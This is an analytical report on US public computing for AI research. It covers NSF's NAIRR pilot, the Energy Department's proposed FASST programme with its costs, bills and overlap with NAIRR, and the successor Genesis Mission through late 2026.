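# FASST, the National AI Research Resource and the US debate over public computing for AI

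## The National AI Research Resource and the Energy Department's part in it, to May 2024

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a programme, led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), that gives US researchers and students free access to computing, data, AI models and training. In May 2024, the US Department of Energy (DOE) proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a programme to build large AI systems at its national laboratories. Both are examples of public compute, which is computing power for AI that a government owns or pays for and allocates for public purposes. Because both relied on DOE's supercomputers and needed money from Congress, a legislator could reasonably ask whether NAIRR already covered what FASST proposed.

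Several of DOE's 17 laboratories run the country's largest public supercomputers. In the months before it announced FASST, DOE was already lending some of that equipment to NAIRR.

### Why universities ran short of computing

Training a large AI model takes a huge number of calculations on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the cost rises steeply with the size of the model. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force's blueprint for the resource, cites published estimates that training a language model cost about $50,000 for 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), $200,000 for 340 million and $1.6 million for 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. A university group might be able to cover the smallest of those costs with a grant, but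 probably not the largest. The task force concluded that access to computing and data had become concentrated in big companies, rich universities and national laboratories, and that this was contributing to a "brain drain" of researchers into a few corporations.

Using other people's models costs money too. At a House Science Committee hearing in February 2024, a vice president of Georgia Tech described a researcher who switched from ChatGPT 3.5 to ChatGPT 4 and used up an institute's monthly budget of $1,000 in a day. McKenzie (2024), in *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure*, reported the story and put the university's spending on AI-related research at around $200 million a year, so the shortfall partly reflects how the institute set its budget. The dean of engineering at Oakland University in Michigan said at the same hearing that the situation was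 harder at less research-intensive universities like Oakland.

NSF also surveyed researchers. Katie Antypas, who ran its office for research computing, presented early results from about 1,000 responses in April 2024. In *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* (2024), she quoted one respondent who wrote, "We barely have enough to train the smallest models." Another wanted "just computation", and others asked for guidance or easier access to data. Researchers who wanted free computing were probably more likely to respond, so the responses are better evidence of what kinds of help researchers sought than of how many lacked computing.

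### From a study to a plan

Congress normally acts twice before a federal programme spends money. An authorization lets the programme exist and may cap its spending, and an appropriation provides the money. An authorized programme can wait years for an appropriation, though an agency can sometimes start something small with funds it already holds. In spring 2024 the full NAIRR had neither an authorization nor an appropriation. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to authorize it, was still before Congress, and Antypas noted on her slides that Congress had appropriated nothing for it.

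In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to set up a task force to judge whether a national resource was feasible and draw up a plan for one. According to NSF, the law called for 12 experts, four each from government, higher education and private organisations. One member, Frederick Streitz, was chief computational scientist at Lawrence Livermore, a DOE laboratory. The group began work in June 2021, held 11 public meetings, and published an interim report in May 2022 and its final report on January 24, 2023. The accompanying White House announcement, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), described cutting-edge AI research as often inaccessible to people outside well-resourced companies and institutions.

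The task force put the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years:

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers (computing, data, software, training) | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity (portal, user support, coordination) | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
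| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion |

The rows add up to $2.65 billion, so the headline figure rounds down by $50 million. The uncertainty in the top row is much larger. The NAIRR Task Force based that row on one agency's spending on advanced computing between fiscal years 2016 and 2021, adjusted for oversubscription of about 125 percent. This gave a little over $1 billion for some 19,000 users, or roughly $53,000 per user over the six years. The task force then allowed for growth in the field and for data, software and training.

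At the old rate, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people. The task force's goal for full operation was 140 to 180 million hours on machines with four GPUs each, enough to give 150,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours apiece. If those are annual hours, as seems natural, $375 million a year would allow 52 to 67 cents for each hour on one GPU, leaving nothing for data or training. Computing gets cheaper, and many users would need less than the historical average, so the goal was not absurd. But $2.6 billion looks like a low estimate for the system the task force described, leaving aside whether that system was big enough.

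The NAIRR task force distinguished capacity, the ability to support many users, from capability, the ability to train the most demanding models. It wanted NAIRR to have both, including at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters. Both uses draw on the same computing time. By the task force's figures, full capacity could instead support 75,000 users plus up to 120 teams a year working on problems the size of GPT-3, so each such team would use as much computing as 625 ordinary users.

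The money was to go out in rounds of $750 million every two years, so that new equipment would keep arriving as the old wore out. Each round would fund at least six providers for up to six years. No award could exceed $200 million, of which about $90 million would go to buying equipment and $110 million to running it.

A majority of the task force recommended NSF as the administrative home. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the direction, and an independent organisation outside government would handle daily operations without owning most of the hardware. Congress would give the computing money to the agencies that funded each provider. DOE would therefore have a seat on the committee and possibly its own appropriation for the machines it supplied.

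### How the pilot works

Since the full resource would take about two years to set up, the task force suggested starting with a pilot that used existing machines and some supplementary funds. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave NSF 90 days to launch one. Agencies, academics and companies met at NSF on November 7 to begin the design, NSF reported, and the pilot opened on January 24, 2024, exactly a year after the task force's final report. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former co-chair of the task force who had moved to NSF, told Congress that the pilot would run for two years as a proof of concept. Her testimony, *Federal Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries* (2024), presents the pilot as following the task force's framework, but she explained at the hearing that it ran on existing agency resources and gifts in kind from companies, according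 to McKenzie.

NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* counts 11 federal agencies and 25 outside organisations as participants at the launch. According to NSF's list of pledges, the chipmaker NVIDIA offered $30 million in support, including $24 million in cloud computing, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and the effects of AI on society, plus up to $250,000 in access for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered 10 climate researchers access to its Claude model. The pledges with a stated dollar value total about $57 million, roughly an eighth of what the task force had budgeted for the first year. That total relies on the donors' own valuations and excludes the government machines and the gifts that companies measured in hours or licences.

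Researchers and educators at US universities, non-profits, government agencies and federally funded laboratories may apply to the NAIRR Pilot, as may start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. According to the pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants may use up to three pages for the main proposal and should justify the amount of computing they request. In the opening call, the pilot judged proposals on their fit with the call's theme, their readiness and technical feasibility, the team's experience, and the need for advanced computing. A matching committee then pairs approved requests with suitable machines. Antypas thanked the nine members of the working group that oversees this process, three of whom came from DOE's Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories.

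Successful applicants receive an allocation, which is either time on a particular computer or credits for a cloud service or model. It includes no money for salaries or students; Antypas said the pilot "does not fund end-user research". The opening call was for projects that could finish within six months. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page, awards from May 2024 lasted twelve months, and requests received by the 15th of a month were answered by the end of it, which is quick for federal grants. This arrangement suits people who already have staff and a project and lack only computing resources, which may not describe the less wealthy institutions that the task force most wanted to reach.

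### What DOE supplied

DOE's largest contribution was time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. DOE had planned to retire the machine at the end of 2023 but kept it running until October 2024, as announced in its *DOE Advancing Safe and Secure AI Research Infrastructure* (2024). It also opened the AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, a set of machines built around AI chips from Cerebras, Graphcore, Groq and SambaNova, where researchers can try alternatives to the usual GPUs. DOE's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* also lists scientific datasets on materials, the atmosphere, genomes and nuclear physics, and a course for students on using supercomputers for AI.

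DOE also leads NAIRR Secure jointly with the National Institutes of Health. This part of the pilot supports research on sensitive data, such as medical records, which scientists cannot simply load onto a shared machine. The task force had expected NAIRR's first release to cover only open data, because the legal questions around sensitive data take longer to settle. Some of the work of handling sensitive data had already been done on DOE's Summit, which had clearance for it. Oak Ridge had also worked with the Department of Veterans Affairs on CITADEL, a framework for moving and analysing veterans' health records while protecting their privacy.

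The fullest account of DOE's role from early 2024 is *Testimony of Dr. Georgia Tourassi* (Tourassi, 2024), which Oak Ridge's associate director for computing submitted in writing to the House Science Committee on February 6. Tourassi described the NAIRR work as one of a series of projects that DOE had supported with its computers and expertise, including the Human Genome Project and the response to COVID-19. She called Summit, then the seventh-fastest supercomputer in the world, "ideally suited" to NAIRR Secure. She noted that the views were her own, so the testimony does not commit the department.

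At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, pointed out that Summit, an old machine, would shut down less than halfway through the two-year pilot, and asked how the agencies would replace the lost computing capacity. According to McKenzie, Tourassi replied that DOE had "leaned in to donate, effectively, the supercomputer" without extra funding, and might do so again if there was enough interest. Because DOE was donating without extra funding, it could withdraw if its own budget tightened.

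DOE kept its best equipment out of the pilot. Oak Ridge also had Frontier, which Tourassi described as the world's most powerful supercomputer for open science, but researchers who wanted time on it had to apply through DOE's own competitions. A team at Oak Ridge had used up to 3,072 of Frontier's more than 9,400 nodes for the early stages of training models with as many as a trillion parameters, the size the task force had set as NAIRR's goal.

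Tourassi also described FASST in her testimony, three months before DOE formally proposed it, as a roadmap that the laboratories had drawn up together. She said that NAIRR would build the nation's AI capacity and FASST its capability, borrowing both terms from the task force, which had assigned both roles to NAIRR. DOE was a supplier to NAIRR before it proposed a programme of its own, but the idea for that programme was circulating within two weeks of the pilot's launch.

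### The first 35 awards

NSF and DOE ran the first call for computing time together. They gave priority to work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and set a deadline of March 1, 2024, according to NSF (2024). They received more than 150 requests and on May 6 announced 35 awards in the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Twenty-seven projects received time on NSF-funded computers at centres in Illinois, Texas and Pennsylvania, and the other eight received time on DOE systems.

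Some of the 35 projects dealt with the safety and security of language models, or with ways of training models without exposing private data. Others applied AI to specific problems, such as mapping permafrost damage from satellite images or identifying farm pests. Three of DOE's eight projects used the Argonne testbed, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*. Wenqian Dong of Florida International University planned to build AI models that stand in for the slowest parts of scientific simulations. Lijing Wang of the University of Connecticut would simulate how water moves through 2,000 mountain slopes under different climates, and turn the results into a dataset and a faster forecasting model. Ravi Madduri, who worked at Argonne itself, was to test federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without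 sharing their data.

The agencies opened a second, broader call the same day, this time offering cloud computing and models from companies including Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Department of Energy referred applicants who wanted its newest and fastest machines to INCITE, its long-running competition for supercomputer time. The department announced FASST the next day.

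## What FASST proposed, what it would cost and what it might duplicate, 2023 to January 2025

DOE's laboratories began making the case for FASST about a year before the department announced it. In summer 2022 they held workshops on what AI could do for science, energy and national security, and published the results in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Argonne National Laboratory, 2023). Rick Stevens, who ran computing research at Argonne and helped organise the report, then took its ideas to Congress.

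The laboratories were partly looking for a successor to the Exascale Computing Project, Taylor (2023) reported in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*. The project, a $1.8 billion DOE effort to produce computers capable of a billion billion calculations per second, was about to end. A DOE advisory committee had warned that uncertainty about what came next was "generating much anxiety" among the project's staff, who might leave for private companies. The laboratories therefore had institutional as well as scientific reasons to want another big project. Stevens told the committee that the AI initiative could be "several times or more the scale" of the exascale work.

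Congress had just capped ordinary spending, so Stevens hoped for a special appropriation. The committee's chairman, Dan Reed, thought emergency money was the only viable route.

### Scientific models rather than chatbots

The 2023 report proposed six uses of AI. Four were designing materials, controlling complex machines such as reactors and particle accelerators, running automated laboratories, and writing software. The other two were foundation models, which are trained on broad data so that researchers can adapt them to many tasks, and surrogate models, which are trained to imitate a slow simulation using a fraction of the computing. According to Taylor, the laboratories thought that scientific foundation models would take a "moonshot" level of effort.

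By July 2024, when DOE published its plan in the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the department had reorganised these ideas into four pillars:

- Data: DOE would convert the output of its experiments and simulations into a form suitable for training AI.
- Computing: it would build energy-efficient AI supercomputers and test new kinds of hardware.
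- Models: it would train foundation models for open science and for national security.
- Applications: it would adapt those models to particular jobs, such as managing the power grid or finding battery materials.

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk said the goal was something "like ChatGPT for English — but it speaks physics and chemistry". Helena Fu, then director of DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, said the programme focused less on the general models behind chatbots than on models that work in the language of a science (Axios, *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*).

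*Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology* (Stevens, 2024), a set of slides for DOE's computing advisers, listed 11 possible models. Most covered a single field, such as particle physics, biology, carbon management or nuclear security. A "knowledge integration" model would read the scientific literature, suggest hypotheses and coordinate the other models. But the slides also noted a trend in AI towards "fewer more universal models", and if one large general model does most jobs better than a specialised one, building a family of 11 looks like the wrong choice.

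Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who had left a DOE laboratory for the AI infrastructure industry, thought that DOE had not decided what it wanted to build. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, he wrote that DOE's experts talked about models with trillions of parameters, but the successes they cited were scientific models with a few billion parameters, which take a couple of hours to train. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), the bill to authorize FASST, defined a foundation model as having at least tens of billions of parameters. By that definition, the small models Lockwood described were not foundation models, a distinction that greatly affects the cost.

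### The cost

Stevens gave the fullest account of the programme's size when he presented his slides in May 2024. According to the American Institute of Physics news report *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), he estimated that each model would need around 100 people to develop and evaluate it, and that DOE would need about 2,000 new staff in total. The eleven model teams would account for 1,100 of them, and the other 900 would presumably have prepared data, run computers and supported users. He expected about 200,000 researchers to use the models each day, based on the laboratories' staff and existing outside users.

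Stevens did not put a price on this, saying only that it would fit within the $32 billion a year that a group of senators had proposed for non-defence AI research, which is a loose limit. As a rough estimate, 2,000 new employees at $250,000 a year each with overheads, probably a low figure for a national laboratory, would cost $500 million a year, not counting chips. DOE's fiscal year 2025 request for all its AI projects was $455 million, which was 53 percent more than it spent in 2023 but still too little to pay for the programme he described.

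Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, called the $455 million "a starting point" and told Axios that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. A former congressional staffer briefed by the laboratories in 2023 recalled that they had discussed that level of funding.

In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced their bill, S. 4664, which would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. It would have required DOE to set up at least eight AI centres at its laboratories, give each at least $30 million a year, hire at least 500 researchers, and spend a tenth of the money on education and training. Eight centres at the minimum funding would have cost $240 million a year, another tenth of the annual amount, so DOE would have had wide discretion over the rest.

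A smaller bill followed in September, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or H.R. 9671. Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, proposed $300 million a year for six years and at least two research institutes. The 53 percent increase implies that DOE spent about $297 million on AI in 2023. If the two figures cover similar work, the House bill would have authorized roughly what DOE was already spending a year.

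| Plan | Yearly amount | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, as the task force planned it | $440–450 million | 6 | $2.65 billion |
| DOE's request for all AI projects, fiscal 2025 | $455 million | 1 | $455 million |
| S. 4664 as introduced, July 2024 | $2.4 billion | 5 | $12 billion |
| H.R. 9671, September 2024 | $300 million | 6 | $1.8 billion |
| S. 4664 as reported, November 2024 | No sum for the programme | – | – |

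Under the original Senate bill, FASST would have cost $2.4 billion a year, nearly as much as six years of NAIRR and about twice the $1.15 billion that DOE requested for its entire advanced computing research programme in fiscal 2025. The comparison with NAIRR is a little unfair, because FASST would have paid for scientists, datasets and new models, while NAIRR mostly provides access to computing. But FASST's supporters still needed to explain why DOE should receive more than five times NAIRR's proposed annual budget when Congress had not yet funded NAIRR.

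The Senate energy committee reported a revised bill on November 21, 2024. It kept the eight centres and the 500 researchers but dropped the $2.4 billion authorization, the minimum funding for each centre and the share for training. The change left FASST without an agreed funding level, though it took no money away from DOE because an authorization does not itself provide any.

### Whether industry would do the work

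At the May 2024 launch, Fu said that FASST would tackle problems that the private sector "won't be investing in or can't invest in". Stevens told the advisory committee that companies were interested in scientific AI but "can't afford to do it".

He had made a more careful argument to the Senate the previous September. *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (Stevens, 2023) advised researchers to use commercial systems "as much as possible" but gave three reasons to go beyond them. He said that DOE had thousands of times more scientific data than the largest models had trained on, and companies would never train deeply on it; that scientists doing critical work needed to know what data a model had learned from; and that some work had to stay inside secure facilities.

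These reasons are much better than the claim about affordability. Lockwood pointed out that four customers accounted for almost half of NVIDIA's revenue in a recent quarter, buying in volumes that DOE's computing programmes could not afford. Companies were also building scientific models, and Stevens's own slides featured MatterGen, a Microsoft model that designs materials. But companies lacked DOE's data and, in many fields, a commercial reason to use it. Even SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, agreed that the market had "historically underdeveloped" foundation models for science.

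Lockwood and SIIA were replying to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024), issued in September with a deadline of November 11. Both wanted the department to rely more on industry, but for different things.

Lockwood advised leaving the largest models to companies. Meta had trained Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, in 54 days. He estimated that the same job would occupy all of Frontier, Oak Ridge's exascale machine, for at least three to six months, and that a trillion-parameter model would take at least twice as long. No other scientist could use the machine during that time. He proposed that DOE use companies' most advanced models to generate training data for small scientific models, a process called distillation, and train the small models on its own computers. This would be far cheaper, but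 it would not suit much classified work, because Lockwood expected that DOE might only be able to reach the best models through a company's own online service.

Lockwood also doubted that DOE could keep up. The department asked for bids to build Frontier in 2018, and the machine entered the world rankings in 2022. The AI company xAI and NVIDIA took less than three weeks to get a comparable machine from its first rack to its first job. That figure excludes planning and construction, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but he was probably right that a four-year purchasing cycle is too slow for AI hardware.

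SIIA supported FASST and both bills. It argued mainly that DOE could not reach the planned scale without commercial cloud computing, and it urged the department to use several providers to avoid becoming locked in to one. SIIA's members include companies that would benefit from such contracts. Its claim that DOE needed the commercial cloud also goes too far, because the department could have built more supercomputers, as Stevens suggested. Still, renting would have let DOE start sooner, and SIIA noted that many commercial models were unavailable on the restricted clouds that government agencies use.

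### The overlap with NAIRR

Manchin used the duplication argument in DOE's favour. At the September 2023 hearing, he said the country should build on DOE's existing work "rather than creating duplicate new programs at other agencies", AIP reported. When he introduced his bill, he said using the laboratories instead of starting from scratch would "safeguard taxpayer dollars", according to Utility Dive. But NSF's NAIRR pilot was already running by then, so a critic could have called FASST a duplicate program too.

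The two programmes differed most in purpose and control. Several agencies steer NAIRR, which supports researchers' own projects on machines belonging to many organisations. FASST would have been a central programme under the Secretary of Energy, building models for DOE's missions, largely on DOE's machines. According to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2024), NSF and DOE officials did not expect NAIRR to pay for creating datasets, a large part of FASST's first pillar. NAIRR Secure could handle medical records, but nobody proposed it for nuclear weapons data.

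The users of FASST and the NAIRR are harder to separate. Stevens expected FASST to have 200,000 users a day, and the NAIRR task force had aimed to serve 150,000 researchers and students. Many would have been the same people. DOE's computing centre at Berkeley alone served about 10,000 users from some 800 institutions, and nearly half of those users were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers.

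NAIRR and FASST also overlapped in subject matter. Of the first 150 or so NAIRR pilot projects, 69 percent were basic research in AI and computer science, but those fields received only 33 percent of the computing time. Ecology, earth science, astronomy and materials engineering together received 53 percent. One of the DOE projects that officials highlighted was a foundation model for aquatic sciences, which would have fitted easily into FASST.

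Both bills had a clause on "shared resources" that made the overlap with NAIRR explicit. DOE was to support common datasets, benchmarks, testbeds and high-performance computing for AI, which is close to NAIRR but limited to DOE's missions. The House version ordered DOE to coordinate with NSF and "avoid unnecessary duplication". The Senate clause had no such instruction, even after the committee revised the bill. The House wording was a sensible and easy fix, and the overlap was not a good reason to reject either programme outright.

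Competition for machines was a bigger problem than duplication. Stevens said that building FASST's models could "completely consume" both exascale computers run by DOE's Office of Science, Frontier and Argonne's Aurora, and that DOE would need more supercomputers to keep those two available for other research. Neither he nor DOE said what would happen to outside users otherwise. Presumably, scientists who competed for time on Frontier and Aurora would have had to wait or go elsewhere, and DOE would have had little computing time to lend NAIRR once it shut down Summit. That would have hurt NAIRR, because Summit supported five of the pilot's ten largest projects, while NSF's machines supported one.

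How likely this was depends on the size of the models. At Lockwood's rates, 11 models of a trillion parameters each would have occupied Frontier alone for between five and a half and eleven years. Models of a few billion parameters would have taken little of its time. Stevens's warning suggests he was thinking of large ones.

### China, classified data and nuclear weapons

DOE's supporters also presented FASST as a matter of national security. Manchin wanted to move "before our adversaries do". Stevens told the Senate that the country needed an AI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He cited estimates that China's public investment in AI was $2 billion to $9 billion a year and could reach $26 billion by 2026.

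Such a wide range shows how little anyone knew. When a committee member asked in September 2024 how DOE's investments compared with China's, Ceren Susut, who led DOE's computing research programme, replied that a lack of precise information made a direct comparison difficult. In his slides, Stevens also called the United States "the clear leader in commercial AI". Rivalry with China is therefore a weak argument for FASST without evidence that American companies' lead would not carry over to science and defence.

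The argument from classified data is stronger. DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) relies heavily on simulation to maintain the country's nuclear weapons without explosive testing, and it cannot give its data to a company to train a commercial model. Axios listed modernising the nuclear stockpile among the first likely uses of FASST. According to Taylor, the 2023 report also raised the possibility of using AI-generated designs as a starting point for new weapons systems. Stevens's plan kept these national security models separate from the open scientific ones. However, NNSA had already planned seven pilot projects using AI for fiscal 2025, without waiting for FASST.

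Kaushik supported FASST but saw a danger in this part of it. In a statement to the Senate committee, *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy's Role* (Kaushik, 2023), he warned that a frontier model trained on classified data could give adversaries "a single point of attack". He repeated the warning to Axios at the launch.

The danger arises because a model retains some of what it learned in training. Agencies normally divide secrets into compartments, so that one breach exposes only part of them. A spy who stole a model trained across many compartments, or who could ask it enough questions, might recover material from all of them. SIIA made a similar point about attacks that reconstruct training data from a model. It recommended privacy-enhancing technologies, such as encryption that protects data during processing. Kaushik called for strong cybersecurity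 from the design stage onwards.

Neither thought DOE should avoid classified models altogether. DOE could have limited the damage by training several smaller models, each on a narrow set of secrets and open to few people. But much of a foundation model's appeal is that it combines knowledge from many sources, so splitting it up would have lost some of the benefit.

The senators who revised S. 4664 were worried about the laboratories' security more generally and added a section on screening foreign visitors. They noted that DOE had given about 40,000 foreign citizens access to laboratory sites, information or technology in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. Those figures count all kinds of access and do not show that anyone reached classified material.

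### How FASST lapsed

FASST never received the emergency money its backers had hoped for in 2023. For fiscal 2025, Senate appropriators proposed $100 million for it, about 4 percent of the yearly sum in the original Senate bill. The advisory committee's minutes record no equivalent in the House proposal. Fu told the committee that her office, which was coordinating FASST planning, had no budget.

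The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9671 in the autumn, and the Senate energy committee reported S. 4664 in November, but neither chamber passed its bill. Both bills expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, the day Manchin retired from the Senate.

DOE could still pursue parts of the idea under older laws. Congress had created a DOE research programme on AI in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2021, and President Biden ordered the department in 2023 to help build scientific foundation models, using only money it already had. In fiscal 2024 DOE planned to spend $67 million over three years on 11 projects on AI for science, some of them on foundation models, after receiving more than 500 preliminary proposals. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. DOE's next large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, began with a Trump executive order in November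 2025.

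## After FASST: the Genesis Mission and NAIRR, 2025 and 2026

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put DOE in charge, with Darío Gil, its under secretary for science, as director. DOE's stated aim is for American science and engineering to become twice as productive and influential within ten years. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright likened the effort to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, but that the order committed no money to it.

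### What the order told DOE to build

The order's main project is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to combine DOE's supercomputers, secure cloud services and the government's scientific datasets in one system. Researchers would use it to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, for example to test a hypothesis or run part of an experiment. The American Science Cloud, one of the first parts to receive funding, is to provide shared data and computing for the platform.

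DOE had 90 days to list the computing available from the government and companies, 120 days to choose the first datasets and plan how to bring them in safely, and 240 days to review its capacity for AI-directed experiments and manufacturing. It also had to propose at least 20 scientific challenges for the White House to review.

Each of FASST's four pillars has a counterpart in Genesis:

| Pillar | FASST, 2024 | Genesis Mission |
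|---|---|---|
| Data | DOE's own experiments and simulations, converted for training AI | Data from many agencies, plus proprietary and synthetic data |
| Computing | New energy-efficient AI supercomputers and tests of new hardware | Existing federal machines, cloud services and new machines built with companies |
| Models | Foundation models for open science and for national security | Scientific foundation models, plus agents that use them |
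| Applications | Models adapted to jobs such as managing the power grid | A list of national challenges, updated every year |

Most of FASST's technical plan therefore survived. Even the agents had a forerunner in the "knowledge integration" model on Stevens's slides. The nuclear weapons work carried over too, as the challenges the White House announced in July 2026 include designing weapon components faster and tracing nuclear material to its source.

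Genesis gives much more weight to robotic laboratories and quantum computing than FASST did, and it involves other agencies and private companies far more. Gil wants agents to link DOE's conventional supercomputers with future quantum machines in what he calls "an internet of science", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). He named creating frontier models tailored to science as one measure of success. That is easier to check than a doubling of scientific productivity, but DOE could build such models without making scientists more productive.

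The order contained no equivalent of the eight research centres and 500 new researchers in the Senate's FASST bill. Its six priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. Carbon management, the subject of one of Stevens's 11 proposed models, is not among them or among the 18 challenges listed in July. Lockwood read the choice of fields as an implicit downgrading of all basic science. This seemed a fair worry in 2025, but the July list included a search for discoveries in more than 150 petabytes of NASA's space data, so basic science has kept at least some place in the programme.

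### New money and relabelled money

Gil announced the first $320 million at a House Science Committee hearing in December 2025. FedScoop reported that the money would fund the initial work of preparing the laboratories' data and building models from it. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that most of the money went to the national laboratories, including $30 million to Argonne for a consortium on AI models.

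Lockwood argues that DOE "recolored" existing funds as Genesis money. Besides the $30 million for the consortium and $40 million for the American Science Cloud, he lists $79 million for SciDAC, a DOE programme dating from 2001 that pairs scientists with computing specialists, and $16 million for DIII-D, an even older fusion experiment in San Diego. SciDAC and DIII-D account for $95 million, or 30 percent of the $320 million total. His four items together cover only about half of the total, so they support his claim that a good deal of the funding predated Genesis, but not his broader suggestion that DOE was labelling all its money this way. The older programmes could also be using their share for new work.

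In March 2026 DOE offered research teams another $293 million. As Lockwood understands it, DOE took this money from the research budgets of its programme offices and made those offices' researchers compete to win it back. Teams could apply for less than $1 million over six to nine months, or about $5 million over several years. Teams essentially had to include a company, which had to sign a binding letter of commitment.

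DOE selected 278 projects in July. If they shared the $293 million, the average award was just over $1 million, and at most 58 teams could have received $5 million each. Most awards would then have been small and short, enough to test an idea but not to train a large model.

Whether Genesis diverts research funds depends on what happened to the rest of DOE's science budget. Congress gave the Office of Science $8.4 billion for fiscal 2026, $160 million more than in 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. It rejected a White House proposal to cut the office by $1.1 billion. DOE's overall science budget therefore grew, but by less than the $293 million Genesis call. If the whole call came out of that year's Office of Science budget, at least $133 million would have had to come from money already supporting other work.

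In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. He and Lockwood may partly disagree about what counts as diversion. A physicist who loses a grant but wins a Genesis award for similar work with an AI component has lost some freedom but not necessarily any income. One who has no use for AI in their work, or who cannot find a company to sign the letter, could lose both.

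The largest figure attached to Genesis is the more than $5 billion in federal commitments that the White House announced in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). More than 15 agencies would contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. The White House gave no breakdown by agency or year. Congress had not yet passed any 2027 appropriations for Genesis, so the agencies were pledging resources they already had or hoped to get. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that day that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion is probably a better indication of how agencies will direct their research than of how much research there will be.

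Companies have pledged a further $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). That is more than 40 times the total of the pledges that had a stated dollar value when the NAIRR pilot launched. Much of the support is in kind, and a dollar of cloud credit at list price costs the company less than a dollar to provide. About 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium by November 2026, up from about 40 in July.

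### What Congress has offered

For fiscal 2027, the White House proposed a new DOE office for AI and quantum technology with a $1.2 billion budget. *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*, a newsletter on research funding, linked that sum to seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Wilkinson reported that both chambers rejected the request.

Neither chamber rejected Genesis itself. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, $125 million more than in 2026, with increases for AI, including Genesis. In November, Senate appropriators released a draft that would cap Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. This is less than two-fifths of what the White House wanted for the new office and about a fifth of the yearly sum in the original FASST bill. It is also very close to DOE's fiscal 2025 request for all its AI projects,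 which Kaushik had called "a starting point".

In late November, Congress had still not agreed on a final bill. A stopgap law, due to expire at midnight on December 11, 2026, held DOE to 2026 funding levels. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

He has a good case that the goals have outgrown the budget. Since the launch, the administration has added quantum computing targets and about a dozen partner agencies. Gil said that preparing old datasets for AI still required "a huge amount of effort". Companies can donate computing time, but they are less likely to pay laboratory staff to clean up decades of records.

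### Who owns the new supercomputers

DOE traditionally buys its large supercomputers and gives researchers time on them through competitions such as INCITE. Genesis relies partly on companies to help finance machines at the laboratories, and those companies expect something in return.

Lockwood lists three Genesis machines. Lux, at Oak Ridge, is to have about 10,000 AMD chips, and Equinox, at Argonne, about 10,000 from NVIDIA, a size he calls "modest". Solstice, also at Argonne, will use NVIDIA chips too. He describes Lux and Solstice as Oracle cloud supercomputers, which suggests that Oracle will own or at least operate them while the laboratories provide the site.

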